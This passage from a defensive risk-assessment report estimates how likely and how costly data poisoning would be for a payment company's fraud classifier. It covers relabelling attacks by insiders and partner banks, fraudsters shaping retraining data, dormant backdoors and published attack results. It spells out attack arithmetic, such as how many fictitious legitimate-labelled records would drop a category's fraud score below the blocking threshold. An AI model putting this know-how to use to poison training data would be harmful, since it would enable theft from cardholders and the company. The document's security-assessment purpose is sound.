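Each retraining on live data gives thieves another chance to influence the model. If a fraudulent payment that the classifier missed enters the training set before anybody corrects its label, the new model may be slightly more likely to classify similar payments as legitimate, and the thief can then try a larger one. This risk is greater when payments enter the training set quickly, because cardholders have had less time to notice and report the fraud.

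Paladini and colleagues simulated this cycle over eight weeks, with 30 victims in each run and detectors that retrained every one or two weeks. In each round, the attacker studied the victims' past payments, generated frauds to resemble them and tested these on a substitute model trained on other bank data. The attacker submitted only the frauds that the substitute passed, then waited for the bank to retrain. When the attacker had little or no knowledge of the bank's system, the substitute rejected about nine in ten of the generated frauds, and the bank's detector passed between 49% and 83% of those submitted. Once the detector caught a fraud, the bank protected that victim's account, which left the attacker with one fewer account to steal from.

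Going by the published figures, the injected frauds made up between about 0.011% and 0.024% of all transactions in these runs. If the total is the roughly 471,000 transfers in the dataset under attack, that is only 50 to 110 payments. This bears on the objection by Lunghi and colleagues that fraudsters can hardly inject enough transactions to affect training. The simulated thieves stole increasing amounts with very few injected records, but their strategies raised the amounts in any case, and weekly and two-weekly retraining mostly gave similar results. It is therefore hard to say how much of their success came from poisoning the model and how much from evading it. More frequent retraining had the clearest effect on a neural network whose details the attacker knew completely, where the thefts came to almost twice as much with weekly retraining.

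Recent records may also have more influence than old ones. The simulated attacker with no knowledge of the target assumed that a transaction's weight in training falls steadily with its age. If a detector works this way, an undetected theft from last week influences it more than a legitimate transaction from last year.

The same cycle exists outside banking. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) considers a detector that predicts a plant's sensor readings and periodically retrains on new ones. The detector raises an alarm only when every reading in a short window differs from its prediction by more than a threshold. An attacker who wants false readings in the training data must keep at least one reading in each window within that threshold, so the current model limits how fast the attacker can shift the next model. *WAPP* (2026) examines web firewalls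 that learn from live traffic which requests to allow. It likewise treats the population of training requests as part of the attack surface.

Retraining is hard to give up. Lunghi and colleagues note that fraud detection systems must adapt continuously because customers' habits change. But continuous training places part of the training data in the live system, as OWASP points out. This adds to the number of insiders to consider, because the people who operate that system may be able to write to the data even if they have never seen the data scientists' database.

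### What partner data adds

The 40,000 transactions from the two banks went through similar steps, handled by the banks' own analysts, administrators and scripts, before reaching the payment company, which sees only the final file.

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), written jointly with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and several other agencies, warns that data collected by a third party may be inaccurate by accident or through malice. It advises organisations to check a dataset before taking it in and to attach a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that reveals any later change. From then on, the organisation must protect the data against insiders and intruders. The payment company could use such a signature to prove that a bank's file hasn't changed since it arrived, but not that the labels were right on arrival. If the bank signs the file itself, the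 signature would also reveal changes made between signing and arrival, but not that an employee had relabelled thefts last spring, before the file was signed.

The company may also not know the banks' labelling rules. One bank might count every disputed payment as fraud, and the other only those that an investigator has confirmed. Suppose each bank supplies 20,000 transactions, 200 of them labelled "fraud". If someone at one bank relabelled 100 of those 200 as legitimate, that bank's fraud share would fall from 1% to 0.5%, which the company could easily notice. But a stricter labelling rule could produce the same fall, and the company couldn't tell which had happened without asking the bank.

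The company may also not know who else handles the data. A bank may send disputed payments to an outside firm for review, and that firm may use subcontractors. OWASP gives a similar example, in which a vendor trains a model on data from two sources, one of them labelled by another vendor. Written records of provenance help, but OWASP concedes that they can be false or incomplete, and that a buyer may see too little of what happens earlier in the supply chain.

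A partner's staff can change only the data the partner supplies. If the banks supplied 30 of the 150 thefts in the merchant category, relabelling all 30 would lower the score from 75% to 60%, and the company would still block these payments. But someone at a bank could also invent records. Adding 100 fictitious payments that look like the thefts, all labelled "legitimate", would lower the score to 150/300, or 50%. The company blocks only payments that score above 50%, so it would let these through. The 100 extra rows would make the banks' delivery 0.25% larger, which is unlikely to raise suspicion.

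Some in-house data has the same weaknesses. OWASP notes that a supply chain can include an organisation's own departments. If the data scientists have never read the complaints team's labelling rules, they are relying on that team much as they rely on the banks. But the company can order its complaints team to hand over the rules, case files and logs, while it can ask a bank only for what the agreement allows.

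### How much access practitioners report

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the access that academic attacks assume with the access that exists in industry. The researchers used personal contacts, social media and online communities to recruit people who worked with AI, and 271 of them answered at least part of an anonymous questionnaire between April and July 2023. Most respondents worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America, and only 4.8%, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance.

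About 18 respondents (6.6%) said that third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said that the data was not accessible. In addition, 4.7% said that third parties could also submit inputs to the finished model, which a backdoor attack usually requires.

Grosse and colleagues asked what share of the training data came from public sources such as the internet. They used this share as a proxy for how much of the data a third party could alter, which they did not ask about directly. They compared the answers with the amounts of data altered in the poisoning papers that Cinà and colleagues had reviewed.

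| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that altered this much | Respondents with this much public data |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | At most about 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | At most about 30.3% |

Another 20.7% of respondents gave no answer. The single paper under 10% was added to the 16 from the review. The last two percentages are estimates, because the questionnaire's ranges didn't match those of the papers. Most of the papers studied the range that practitioners reported least often, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers' assumptions are often too generous to the attacker.

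However, the middle range may look emptier than it is, because the answer options jumped from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%" and respondents with a share in between had no suitable answer. They were also describing their own systems, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only channels known to practitioners, so the real exposure may be higher.

A more serious limitation for internally collected data is that the access questions were about third parties and the stand-in covered only public sources. The payment company could truthfully answer that third parties cannot access its training data and that none of it comes from public sources, even though two banks supply a fifth of its records, thieves choose the details of nearly all its fraud examples, and an unknown number of employees may be able to edit the rest. The survey is good evidence that strangers seldom have direct access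 to training data, but it doesn't measure the access of employees, partners or customers.

An attacker may need to alter less than 10% of the data. For the payment company, 10–30% would be 20,000 to 60,000 transactions, but altering 100 well-chosen ones might be enough. Even random changes to less than 10% of the data can do harm. *When AI Meets Wall Street* cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%. For the payment company, however, 5% would still be 10,000 labels, far more than 100.

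Software is one possible entry point. In the survey, 88.8% of respondents used open-source code to develop their models, and 36.5% used proprietary tools. Tampered components could therefore affect nearly all of them, but Grosse and colleagues call such attacks complex because the attacker must first get the altered library onto the victim's machine.

No later survey seems to have repeated these questions. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) similarly complains that most poisoning research on language models assumes the attacker can inject or modify data, although developers usually control it carefully and can protect it with encryption and role-based access (permissions based on a person's job). The paper bases this argument on good practice, not on measurements. Even with role-based access, some people can still write to the data, and the payment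 company has to list them.

### Access to the fraud classifier's data

Each trace in the table below exists only if someone has kept the relevant record. An outsider who steals an account has the same access as its owner at every step.

| Step | Who can write | What they could change | What trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Thieves and customers | The details of their own new payments | An accurate log entry, and perhaps a later complaint |
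| Collection | Engineers who release the payment software | Which payments the software records, and with what details | The release history, and a mismatch with the money that moved |
| Transfer | Operators of the copying job, or an intruder in it | Any record in transit | A difference between the original and the copy |
| Storage | Database administrators and some engineers | Any field of any stored record | The log of edits, and differences from backups |
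| Labelling | Fraud analysts and contracted labellers, with cardholders influencing them through complaints | The labels of the cases they handle | Case files, earlier labels and the labeller's identity |
| Partner delivery | The banks' staff and subcontractors, or an intruder at either | Anything in the 40,000 partner records, including invented ones | Logs held by the banks; the company sees only differences between deliveries |
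| Cleaning and merging | Data engineers and data-processing software | Any record, including many at once | Script history, component versions, and differences between the merged file and its sources |
| Training | Engineers who maintain the training program, and the libraries it uses | Which records count, how much, and in what order | Code history, component versions, and a different result when a clean version repeats the run |
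| Retraining on live data | Everyone above, and operators of the live system | New records and labels before each retraining | Saved copies of each training set, and the live system's logs |

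## Estimating the likelihood of an attack

Most people who could alter the payment company's data will never try, and some who try will fail. The company wants to know the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a year. An attack succeeds if the classifier starts passing the thefts the attacker wanted it to pass. The company has to build its estimate from parts, some of which are much easier to measure than others.

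### Evidence for each factor

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* lists seven factors for rating the probability of an attack: the attacker's access, the risk of getting caught, the attacker's capabilities, the system's susceptibility, motive, the number of potential attackers, and data on past incidents and attempts. The list has no units or weights, so the assessor has to decide what counts as evidence.

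Access is the easiest to document. The company can export the permissions for its database, labelling tool and data scripts, then count the accounts that can change a label and those that changed one in the last three months. If 60 accounts have the right and 20 use it, 40 people can change labels but don't need to for their work. A shared account counts once for each person who knows the password. The company can ask the two partner banks for the same lists, and should widen its estimate if they refuse.

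A company can test how likely an attacker is to be caught. With management's permission, an analyst mislabels 20 thefts, waits to see whether anyone questions the changes, and restores the labels before the next training run. If reviewers notice two, the detection rate is about 10%, although with so few changes the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. This rate affects whether an attack would succeed, but an analyst's decision to attempt one depends partly on whether they expect to be caught. The company should therefore also ask its analysts, anonymously, whether they think anyone would notice.

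Capability matters less for insiders than in most security assessments. An analyst who mislabels a theft needs no skill beyond the job, and an administrator needs one database command. Choosing a merchant category that will sway the classifier takes more knowledge, so the assessor should find out who can see the merchant codes, the fraud counts and the blocking threshold. Thieves have a harder task; for example, the simulated fraudsters in Paladini and colleagues' experiments trained a substitute model on other bank data before they submitted anything. The company's fraud investigators can look for signs of similar effort, such as runs of small payments whose amounts rise gradually after each retraining.

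To measure susceptibility, the company can attack a copy of its own system. It relabels up to 100 thefts in one merchant category, retrains, and counts the test thefts that now get through. It repeats this for other categories and with different random seeds, because neural networks can respond erratically to the same amount of poison. If the attack works in 8 of 20 categories, an attacker has a 40% chance of success when picking a category at random, and a much better chance if they can run the same experiment first.

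Motive is harder to observe. OWASP suggests asking what an attacker would gain from misleading the model, and whether the attacker might be a disgruntled employee, a competitor or someone who wants fame. In its example, a patient who sends in a photograph for a skin diagnosis normally gains nothing from a wrong answer, but might if a faked disease would bring compensation from a restaurant. A thief has an obvious motive to mislead a fraud classifier. For employees, the evidence is indirect and consists of past internal fraud cases, unresolved grievances, and reports of criminals offering staff money for help.

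An attack is more likely when more people are able to carry one out. If 20 employees can change labels, and each has a 0.05% chance of trying to poison the dataset in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9995²⁰, or about 1%. With 200 such employees, it would be about 9.5%. This calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which would be wrong if, for example, a pay cut angered all of them at once.

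Incident data should start with the company's own records: disciplinary cases, labels reversed without a reason, and unexplained drops in the share of fraud caught within one category. A short history without incidents is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a successful attack were 10% a year, the company would still have a 35% chance of going ten years without one.

### Attempt frequency and chance of success in FAIR

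Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for turning such evidence into numbers. In the version set out in the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), the frequency of harmful events depends on threat event frequency, which is how often somebody acts in a way that may cause a loss, and susceptibility, which is the probability that such an act does cause one. The result can be a rate, such as one loss in 20 years, or the equivalent probability, a 5% chance of a loss in the next 12 months.

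Threat event frequency depends on contact frequency, which is how often a potential attacker is in a position to act, and probability of action, which is the chance that the attacker then does so. A database administrator is in contact with the training data every working day, so the estimate for insiders depends almost entirely on the probability of action. According to the FAIR Institute, this probability depends on how much the attacker expects to gain, how much effort the act seems to need and how risky it seems. OWASP's motive and risk of getting caught affect the probability of action, while access and the number of attackers mostly affect contact frequency. An assessor who can't estimate the two parts separately may estimate threat event frequency directly.

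Susceptibility depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the controls. FAIR expresses both as percentiles of the whole population of attackers. *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard for FAIR from the industry consortium The Open Group, gives the example of a password that would resist 80% of attackers but faces a group ranked around the 90th percentile.

Percentiles suit password cracking better than poisoning. An analyst who closes a case with the wrong verdict isn't defeating a control by force, and could be anywhere in a ranking of hackers. The Open Group's standard also lets the assessor estimate susceptibility as the fraction of attempts that lead to a loss. The company can base this estimate on the planted labels, which show how often a change goes unnoticed, and the retraining experiment, which shows how often such a change works.

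The Open Group also notes that susceptibility always depends on the kind of attack. Anti-virus software, for example, does not protect a payment system from an employee who wants to commit fraud. Likewise, a signature on a partner bank's file hinders intruders but not the bank's own analysts. The company therefore needs a separate susceptibility figure for each path, because a single figure for the whole dataset would hide these differences.

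### How FRAME scores attacks against a system

FAIR was designed for information security in general. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a largely automated method for machine-learning systems that ranks many types of attack, including poisoning, for people who know their system but aren't specialists in attacking it. It works in six steps:

1. Somebody who knows the system answers a questionnaire with one attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. ChatGPT rewrites the questions beforehand to fit the system. Answers about security and possible harm become scores between 0 and 1.
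2. A ready-made table links each attack to the conditions it needs, such as the ability to alter training data. FRAME multiplies the scores for these conditions to get a raw feasibility, F. It does this separately for attacks triggered digitally and physically.
3. FRAME takes the logarithm of F and rescales it, so that the most feasible attack on the system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
4. It looks up the attack's success rate in a database built from published papers. If no paper matches the system exactly, it averages looser matches and gives them less weight.
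5. It multiplies the rescaled feasibility by the success rate to get a likelihood L for each mode, and combines the two as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).
6. It multiplies the combined likelihood by an impact score and by 10, caps the result at 10, and ranks the attacks.

The published impact formula seems to contain an error. It multiplies together 1 minus each severity score, so the result falls as the harm gets worse, whereas the text says it rises. The correct formula is probably 1 minus that product.

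The company can't read L as a yearly probability because the third step rescales the scores. Suppose three attacks have raw feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. After rescaling, they get 1, 0.5 and 0. If better security made all three a hundred times less feasible, their rescaled scores would not change. The company can use the scores to decide which attack to worry about first, but not to tell whether any of them is likely. The scores also don't account for how often anyone attempts an attack, since the questionnaire assumes there is an attacker.

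The success rates also have weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract them from papers, and the 50 records they checked by hand had an average accuracy score of 0.8. Of the papers, 56% are on computer vision. The experiments on clean-label attacks showed that a published success rate can fall sharply when the victim trains the model slightly differently, so an average taken largely from image attacks is a poor guide to how often an attack that relabels card payments would succeed.

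To validate the method, Shapira and colleagues applied it to six systems in use at different organisations: a model that scores product reviews, a malware classifier for email, traffic steering in a mobile network, image quality ranking, satellite beam control and a product relevance classifier. Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning discussed each set of results and rated it jointly. They gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. They also rated each of the top five attacks, with averages of 9.2 for the accuracy of its score and 8.9 for its relevance.

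These ratings are encouraging but weak evidence. Both groups judged FRAME's answers after seeing them, and it is easier to agree with a plausible ranking than to produce the same one independently. The validation also didn't compare the scores with actual attacks. In the case Shapira and colleagues describe most fully, the product-review model, none of the five top-ranked attacks was poisoning. The payment company could use FRAME to check that it hasn't overlooked a type of attack, but it needs another way to estimate the yearly chance of an attack.

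### A yearly estimate for the fraud classifier

For each path by which altered records could reach the classifier, the company multiplies three numbers:

> p = chance of an attempt in a year × chance that the altered records reach training undetected × chance that they change the model as intended

The first factor corresponds to FAIR's threat event frequency, and the other two together make up susceptibility. The chance that at least one path succeeds is then

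> P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

All the inputs below are invented.

| Path | Attempt in a year | Reaches training undetected | Changes the model as intended | Success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider alters labels | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Somebody at a partner bank alters its data | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Fraudsters shape the payments that the company records | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

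The combined chance of an attack is 1 − 0.998 × 0.997 × 0.99, or about 1.5% a year. Over five years under the same conditions, it would be about 7%. The company's original concern, the relabelling of 100 thefts, requires access to labels, so it falls under the first two paths, which together contribute about 0.5% a year. The table omits two other paths, stolen accounts and tampered software, so the estimate is too low by an unknown amount.

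Since the inputs are guesses, the company should check how much the estimate depends on each. The next table gives the combined yearly chance when one input is ten times lower or higher and the others stay the same. An asterisk marks inputs that reach the 100% maximum before rising tenfold.

| Path | Any one input ten times lower | Attempt ten times higher | Undetected ten times higher | Effect ten times higher |
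|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.7%* | 1.8%* |
| Partner bank | 1.2% | 4.2% | 2.2%* | 1.8%* |
| Fraudsters | 0.6% | 2.5%* | 5.5%* | 10.4% |

The most important input is the chance that payments shaped by fraudsters change the model as intended. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the combined chance falls to 0.6%, and if it is 100%, the combined chance rises to 10.4%. The doubts raised by Lunghi and colleagues support the low value, while the simulations by Paladini and colleagues support a higher one. The company could refine this estimate by adding 100 realistic frauds labelled "legitimate" to a copy of its training set, retraining the model on that copy, and checking which new frauds it misses.

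For insiders and partner banks, the probability that someone attempts an attack is the most uncertain input to the estimate. It depends on people's choices, so experiments on the classifier won't improve it, and the company has to rely on evidence about motive, access and the number of potential attackers.

Using 0.5 for the fraudsters also assumes that they make at most one attempt a year, but groups of spammers made at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's filter within a few months. If the fraudsters ran four separate campaigns a year against the payment company, each with the same 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, and the combined chance across all paths would be 8.2%. The assessor therefore has to define an attempt before estimating how often one occurs.

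#### The independence assumption

The formula for P assumes that success on each path is independent of success on the others. The Open Group makes a similar assumption for FAIR's risk factors. In practice the paths are linked, because a thief might bribe an analyst, and a company that never reads its logs is more exposed to both insiders and partners.

With probabilities this small, dependence between the paths makes little difference. However the paths are related, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 1%, the probability of the most likely path, and 1.5%, the sum of all three. Assuming independence gives a result very close to 1.5%.

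Dependence within a path matters more, because the second and third factors have to describe the people who would attack, and they are not typical of everyone with access. An employee who decides to relabel thefts has probably noticed that nobody reads the logs, and may know which category is easiest to manipulate. If the company estimates its detection rate from how often it catches honest analysts' mistakes, it will overestimate its chance of catching a deliberate change.

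The input estimates can also all be too low or all be too high, because an assessor who is too optimistic about one path is likely to be too optimistic about the others. If all three path probabilities were ten times higher than estimated, the combined chance would be about 14%, and if all were ten times lower, it would be 0.15%.

### Documented incidents

Reports of real attacks offer a check on these guesses. The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE. It doesn't give a rate of attack, because nobody knows how many systems the reports were drawn from. When the security company Trend Micro submitted a case, ATLAS had accepted only 31 since 2020. Some involve attacks other than data poisoning, such as one that cost over $77 million and targeted a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system. The catalogue that preceded ATLAS also included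 exercises. Hack Liberty's *case studies page*, which reproduces part of it, lists a test by Microsoft's security staff on an internal Azure service alongside the corruption of the chatbot Tay.

| Incident | Who did it | What they altered |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot | Twitter users acting together | Data: the messages it learned from |
| Gmail's spam filter | Spammer groups | Labels: mass reports of spam as "not spam" |
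| VirusTotal | An unknown uploader | Data: altered copies of ransomware |
| Google's image search | A group of extremists | Labels: false tags on submitted images |
| ByteDance | An intern, according to the company | Code |

In the VirusTotal case, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in one ransomware family. AVID (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that all the samples had the same compile time and that somebody had used the program metame to generate variants of one original file. Some variants didn't run. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the entry in ATLAS's predecessor, adds that several anti-virus vendors still began to classify the variants as ransomware. The vendors supplied these wrong labels themselves, since the uploader had altered only the data.

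The image search case is a simpler form of mislabelling. Cinà and colleagues report that extremists submitted genuine pictures of portable ovens on wheels, falsely tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", so that searches for the phrase would return them.

The case at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the only one in the table that involves an insider. *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* (Chen) reports that an internal notice accused an intern of tampering with code to disrupt a research project's model training, because he was dissatisfied with how his team allocated resources. Wang and Jin date the alleged tampering to June and July 2024. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that its official projects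 and other operations were unaffected. ByteDance also rejected rumours that the disruption involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. An unnamed source inside the company said the intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigations.

Even if the accusation is true, it describes sabotage of training code, which OWASP would class as model poisoning, and the reported harm was wasted resources. It is still relevant to the insider path because it suggests that a junior person with ordinary access might interfere with training over a workplace grievance, without being paid by criminals. An assessor who counts only employees who could profit from fraud would miss such people.

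In the other four cases, outsiders fed content or labels to a service that learned from the public. These cases support a fairly high estimate of the chance that fraudsters will attempt an attack. They provide almost no evidence about the payment company's other two attack paths, because none involved an employee or a supplier relabelling stored records.

### Few attacks or few discoveries

There are two explanations for such a short list, and they lead to very different estimates.

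The first possibility is that attacks are rare, as the limited third-party access in the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests. Attackers also have easier options. A thief who can get past the classifier today by splitting a payment has little reason to spend months trying to change it, and a corrupt analyst can clear an accomplice's case directly. Cinà and colleagues cite research in which companies that work with machine learning named data poisoning as the threat they feared most, but this fear is not evidence that attacks are common.

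The second explanation is that victims rarely notice attacks or don't disclose them. According to the introduction to ATLAS's predecessor, reproduced by Hack Liberty, machine-learning systems in production have little or no logging and alerting. Targeted relabelling also barely changes overall accuracy and can look like honest error. Victims who do notice may prefer not to tell anyone. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 but, as Fortune (2024) reports, did not confirm this publicly until October, after posts about the affair had spread on Chinese social media. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that a lawsuit against an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China. Without the posts and the lawsuit, the case might never have become known outside the company.

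The absence of reported attacks is weaker evidence that attacks are rare when attacks are less likely to be discovered and reported. Suppose 300 companies with similar classifiers each report a year without a successful attack. If they would have discovered and reported every successful attack, a true rate above 1% a year is hard to believe, because at 1% there is only about a 5% chance of 300 clean reports. If they would have discovered and reported only one in ten, a true rate of 10% would also give about a 5% chance of 300 clean reports.

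The known cases were also noticed in ways that the payment company can't rely on. Anyone who read Tay's messages could see that it had been corrupted. The VirusTotal samples stood out because there were suddenly so many of them, and the campaigns against Gmail involved huge numbers of reports. The lack of other known cases is therefore reasonable evidence that mass campaigns are uncommon outside large public services, but it is very weak evidence about whether an insider has changed 100 labels over a year, since nothing about those changes would attract attention.

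Counts of exposed systems also leave the likelihood of an attack uncertain, because they show what access was available but not how many people used it to poison anything. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which are online stores for packaged software. It reports that 70% of these let anyone write to them, and that it found 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. These findings are mostly relevant to tampering with software and models.

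### Ratings compared with numerical estimates

Many organisations would rate the likelihood as "low" rather than calculate it. OWASP describes the usual method, a heat map that plots each risk by its likelihood and impact so that managers can identify the worst. Ratings are quick to produce and avoid arguments over precise figures that are based on guesses.

Ratings such as "low" and "high" also hide disagreements. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* describes a telecommunications company that used heat maps until 2019. Its security staff found the maps easy to communicate but prone to bias, and unclear about what "red" or "high" meant. Sometimes the rater hadn't defined what they were rating. Two assessors at the payment company could both write "low" when one meant a 0.1% chance of an attack each year and the other meant 5%.

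Ratings are also hard to combine. If "low" means less than 1% a year, ten independent paths with a 0.9% chance each would all be rated low, but the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year would be 8.6%. A heat map with ten green squares wouldn't show the combined risk. The FAIR Institute accepts the use of FAIR for qualitative assessments, but someone still has to decide how to combine the ratings.

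A numerical estimate can look more precise than its inputs justify. The formula gives 1.494406% for the payment company, but at most the first digit is meaningful. The Open Group warns against this false precision and recommends stating ranges. It also warns against concentrating only on the worst case, because analysts then consider whether an attack is possible instead of how probable it is. For example, an administrator could relabel every theft at almost any company, so knowing this doesn't help a company choose between controls.

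A sensible compromise is to use ratings to discard plainly remote paths, and numbers for paths that could change a decision. The payment company might report "about 1.5% a year, plausibly between 0.2% and 14%", and list the inputs beside it. That range is wide, but colleagues can challenge individual inputs. For example, if reviewers caught 18 of the 20 planted labels, the company would have to lower its estimate of 0.5 for the chance that an insider attack goes undetected. No result of that test would clearly contradict a rating of "low".

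## Estimating the impact of a successful attack

A wrong prediction does harm only when somebody or something acts on it. The payment company's classifier directly blocks a payment if the score is above 50% and otherwise allows it. OWASP notes that the ability to trigger actions typically raises the impact of an attack, and that how much depends on the action. Its examples range from adding an entry to a database to closing a watertight door in a ship.

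A person or a fixed rule may catch the model's error before it causes harm, but often only if the error is of one kind. Analysts who review blocked payments will correct many false alarms, but they will never see a theft that the model scored at 25% and therefore did not block. A rule that ignores the model's score gives better protection. If the company phones the cardholder before every payment above $2,000, a poisoned model will rarely cost it more than $2,000 on a single payment.

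The loss also grows with the number of cases. Suppose thieves attempt 250 payments a month, averaging $400 each, in the poisoned merchant category, and a clean classifier would have blocked them all. If the poisoned classifier passes them all, $100,000 goes out each month. If the company gets $20,000 of that back from merchants who haven't yet shipped the goods, it loses $80,000 a month. This figure is probably too low, because thieves who notice that fraudulent payments are getting through in one merchant category will switch to it from others.

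The fault lasts until the company finds and corrects the false labels, since a replacement model trained on the same data will learn from them too. In some systems, however, duration hardly matters. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes how polluted data can make trading software place wrong trades at critical moments, which loses money immediately.

Finally, some harm can be reversed. The payment company can refund a cardholder, and a bank can approve a loan that its poisoned model refused, although by then the applicant may have lost the house. Nobody can reverse the harm from a missed diagnosis once the disease has spread. OWASP also counts indirect consequences, such as regulatory penalties and damage to reputation, which may continue long after the model is repaired.

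### Visible damage and dormant backdoors

Users tend to notice when a model gets worse at everything, which limits how long the harm lasts. In the insurance-claims experiment mentioned earlier, poisoning also cut the fraud classifier's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, according to *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025). An insurer whose classifier started getting a quarter of claims wrong would probably find out within days.

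The size of that drop is doubtful, though. Khan and Abusaqer's classifiers lost at most 5.15 percentage points when the same share of labels, 5%, was flipped. The published accuracy, recall and F1 scores (F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct) are also consistent with each other only if frauds made up about 8% of the claims in the clean test and about 20% in the poisoned one.

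A backdoor has no effect that users would notice until someone uses it. In three of Khan and Abusaqer's 18 backdoor conditions, the poisoned model was slightly more accurate on clean images than the original. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports a similarly small effect on a malware classifier's overall performance.

A better estimate of a backdoor's impact is therefore the amount the company could lose between the first use of the trigger and the moment somebody stops the payments, rather than a steady monthly loss. An attacker could plant a backdoor in January, leave it alone until November, and then use it to get 300 fraudulent payments of $1,900 each approved in one weekend. That would cost the company $570,000, more than six months of missed fraud at $80,000 a month. Waiting also helps the attacker because the company may by then have deleted the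 logs that show who changed the data.

### Poisoning a copy of one's own pipeline

Published attack results depend so heavily on the model and the data that the company needs its own. The retraining experiment suggested earlier can supply them, in five steps:

1. Copy the labelled records and the whole pipeline, including the cleaning scripts, to an isolated environment that can't write to the live system. Set test records aside before altering anything, and check their labels by hand.
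2. Make known alterations at several rates, and keep a list of the altered records. For the merchant category with 150 thefts, the tester might relabel 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of them.
3. Retrain at each rate with several random seeds, say ten. The ten models without alterations show how much results vary by chance.
4. For each model, record the share of thefts caught and the share of legitimate payments blocked, both overall and by merchant category, partner bank and amount. Record the attack success rate next to them.
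5. Delete the poisoned data and models, so that nobody deploys one by mistake.

The company can test the prediction from the earlier calculation that relabelling 50 of the 150 thefts lowers their score to exactly 50%, where an idealised classifier would switch from blocking all such thefts to blocking none. A real classifier will probably change more gradually, and near the threshold the result may depend on the random seed. If four of ten models pass nearly every theft and six pass almost none, the company should report that split, because an average attack success rate of 40% would suggest a moderate loss that none of the models produces.

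The tester should measure success on thefts that were not used to design the attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that attacks without a trigger became much weaker when the target object appeared in a slightly different photograph.

Testing 20 merchant categories at five rates with ten seeds would take 1,000 training runs. Xu and colleagues offer a way to find the most vulnerable inputs first, without running any attack. Their "poisoning distance" uses only a finished clean model:

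> δ = the smallest η > 0 for which f(x; w − ηg) is the wrong label.

Here f(x; w) is the prediction for input x by a model with parameters w, and g is the gradient of the loss on x paired with the wrong label. The formula measures how far the parameters must move, in a single step, before the model misclassifies x. A short distance suggests that x is an easy target. Xu and colleagues also calculate the minimum share of poisoned data needed to reach those altered parameters, but an attacker might cause the same mistake with a smaller share by aiming for different parameters. They tested both measures on images. Calculating the distance requires a model with gradients, so it does not work for a random forest.

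#### Why random alterations are too mild a test

A tester who alters records at random will usually underestimate the damage a deliberate attacker could do. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called SAVAGE that searches for the most harmful pattern of errors in a table. It starts with patterns that depend on one field, keeps the most damaging, and adds more fields to them. For each pattern, it tunes details such as the range of values affected, rerunning the entire pipeline to measure the effect. It works without access to the pipeline's internals.

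Zhu and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 10% of the records corrupted, the most damaging of 100 random attempts left a logistic regression model with an AUC of 0.85. Two established poisoning attacks lowered it to 0.83 and 0.79, and SAVAGE lowered it to 0.58. On census data, SAVAGE pushed the AUC below 0.6 despite every automated cleaning tool tested, and it needed to corrupt only 15% of the records, through wrong labels or selective omission.

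Very harmful patterns of errors can be rare. In a dataset about employees who resign, Zhu and colleagues tried all 5,619 combinations of fields that missing values could depend on, and only 16 lowered the AUC by 0.24 or more. A tester who tried 100 combinations at random would have about a 25% chance of finding any of them. Errors that depended on the label were more likely to be harmful, and relabelling only thefts is such an error.

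For the payment company, 10% would be 20,000 records. SAVAGE's experiments also mostly targeted overall performance. But its users can limit the number of corrupted records and choose which measure to attack, so the company could cap the search at 100 records and minimise the share of thefts caught in any one category.

### Auditing backdoor resistance with Mithridates

Backdoors need a separate test, and nobody can try every possible trigger. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) propose planting a single backdoor that is deliberately easy to learn, whose trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of each input. They argue that a real attacker would have no use for a trigger this large, because it can fool even an unpoisoned image classifier. Any backdoor worth planting would therefore have a smaller or more complicated trigger and need more poisoned data.

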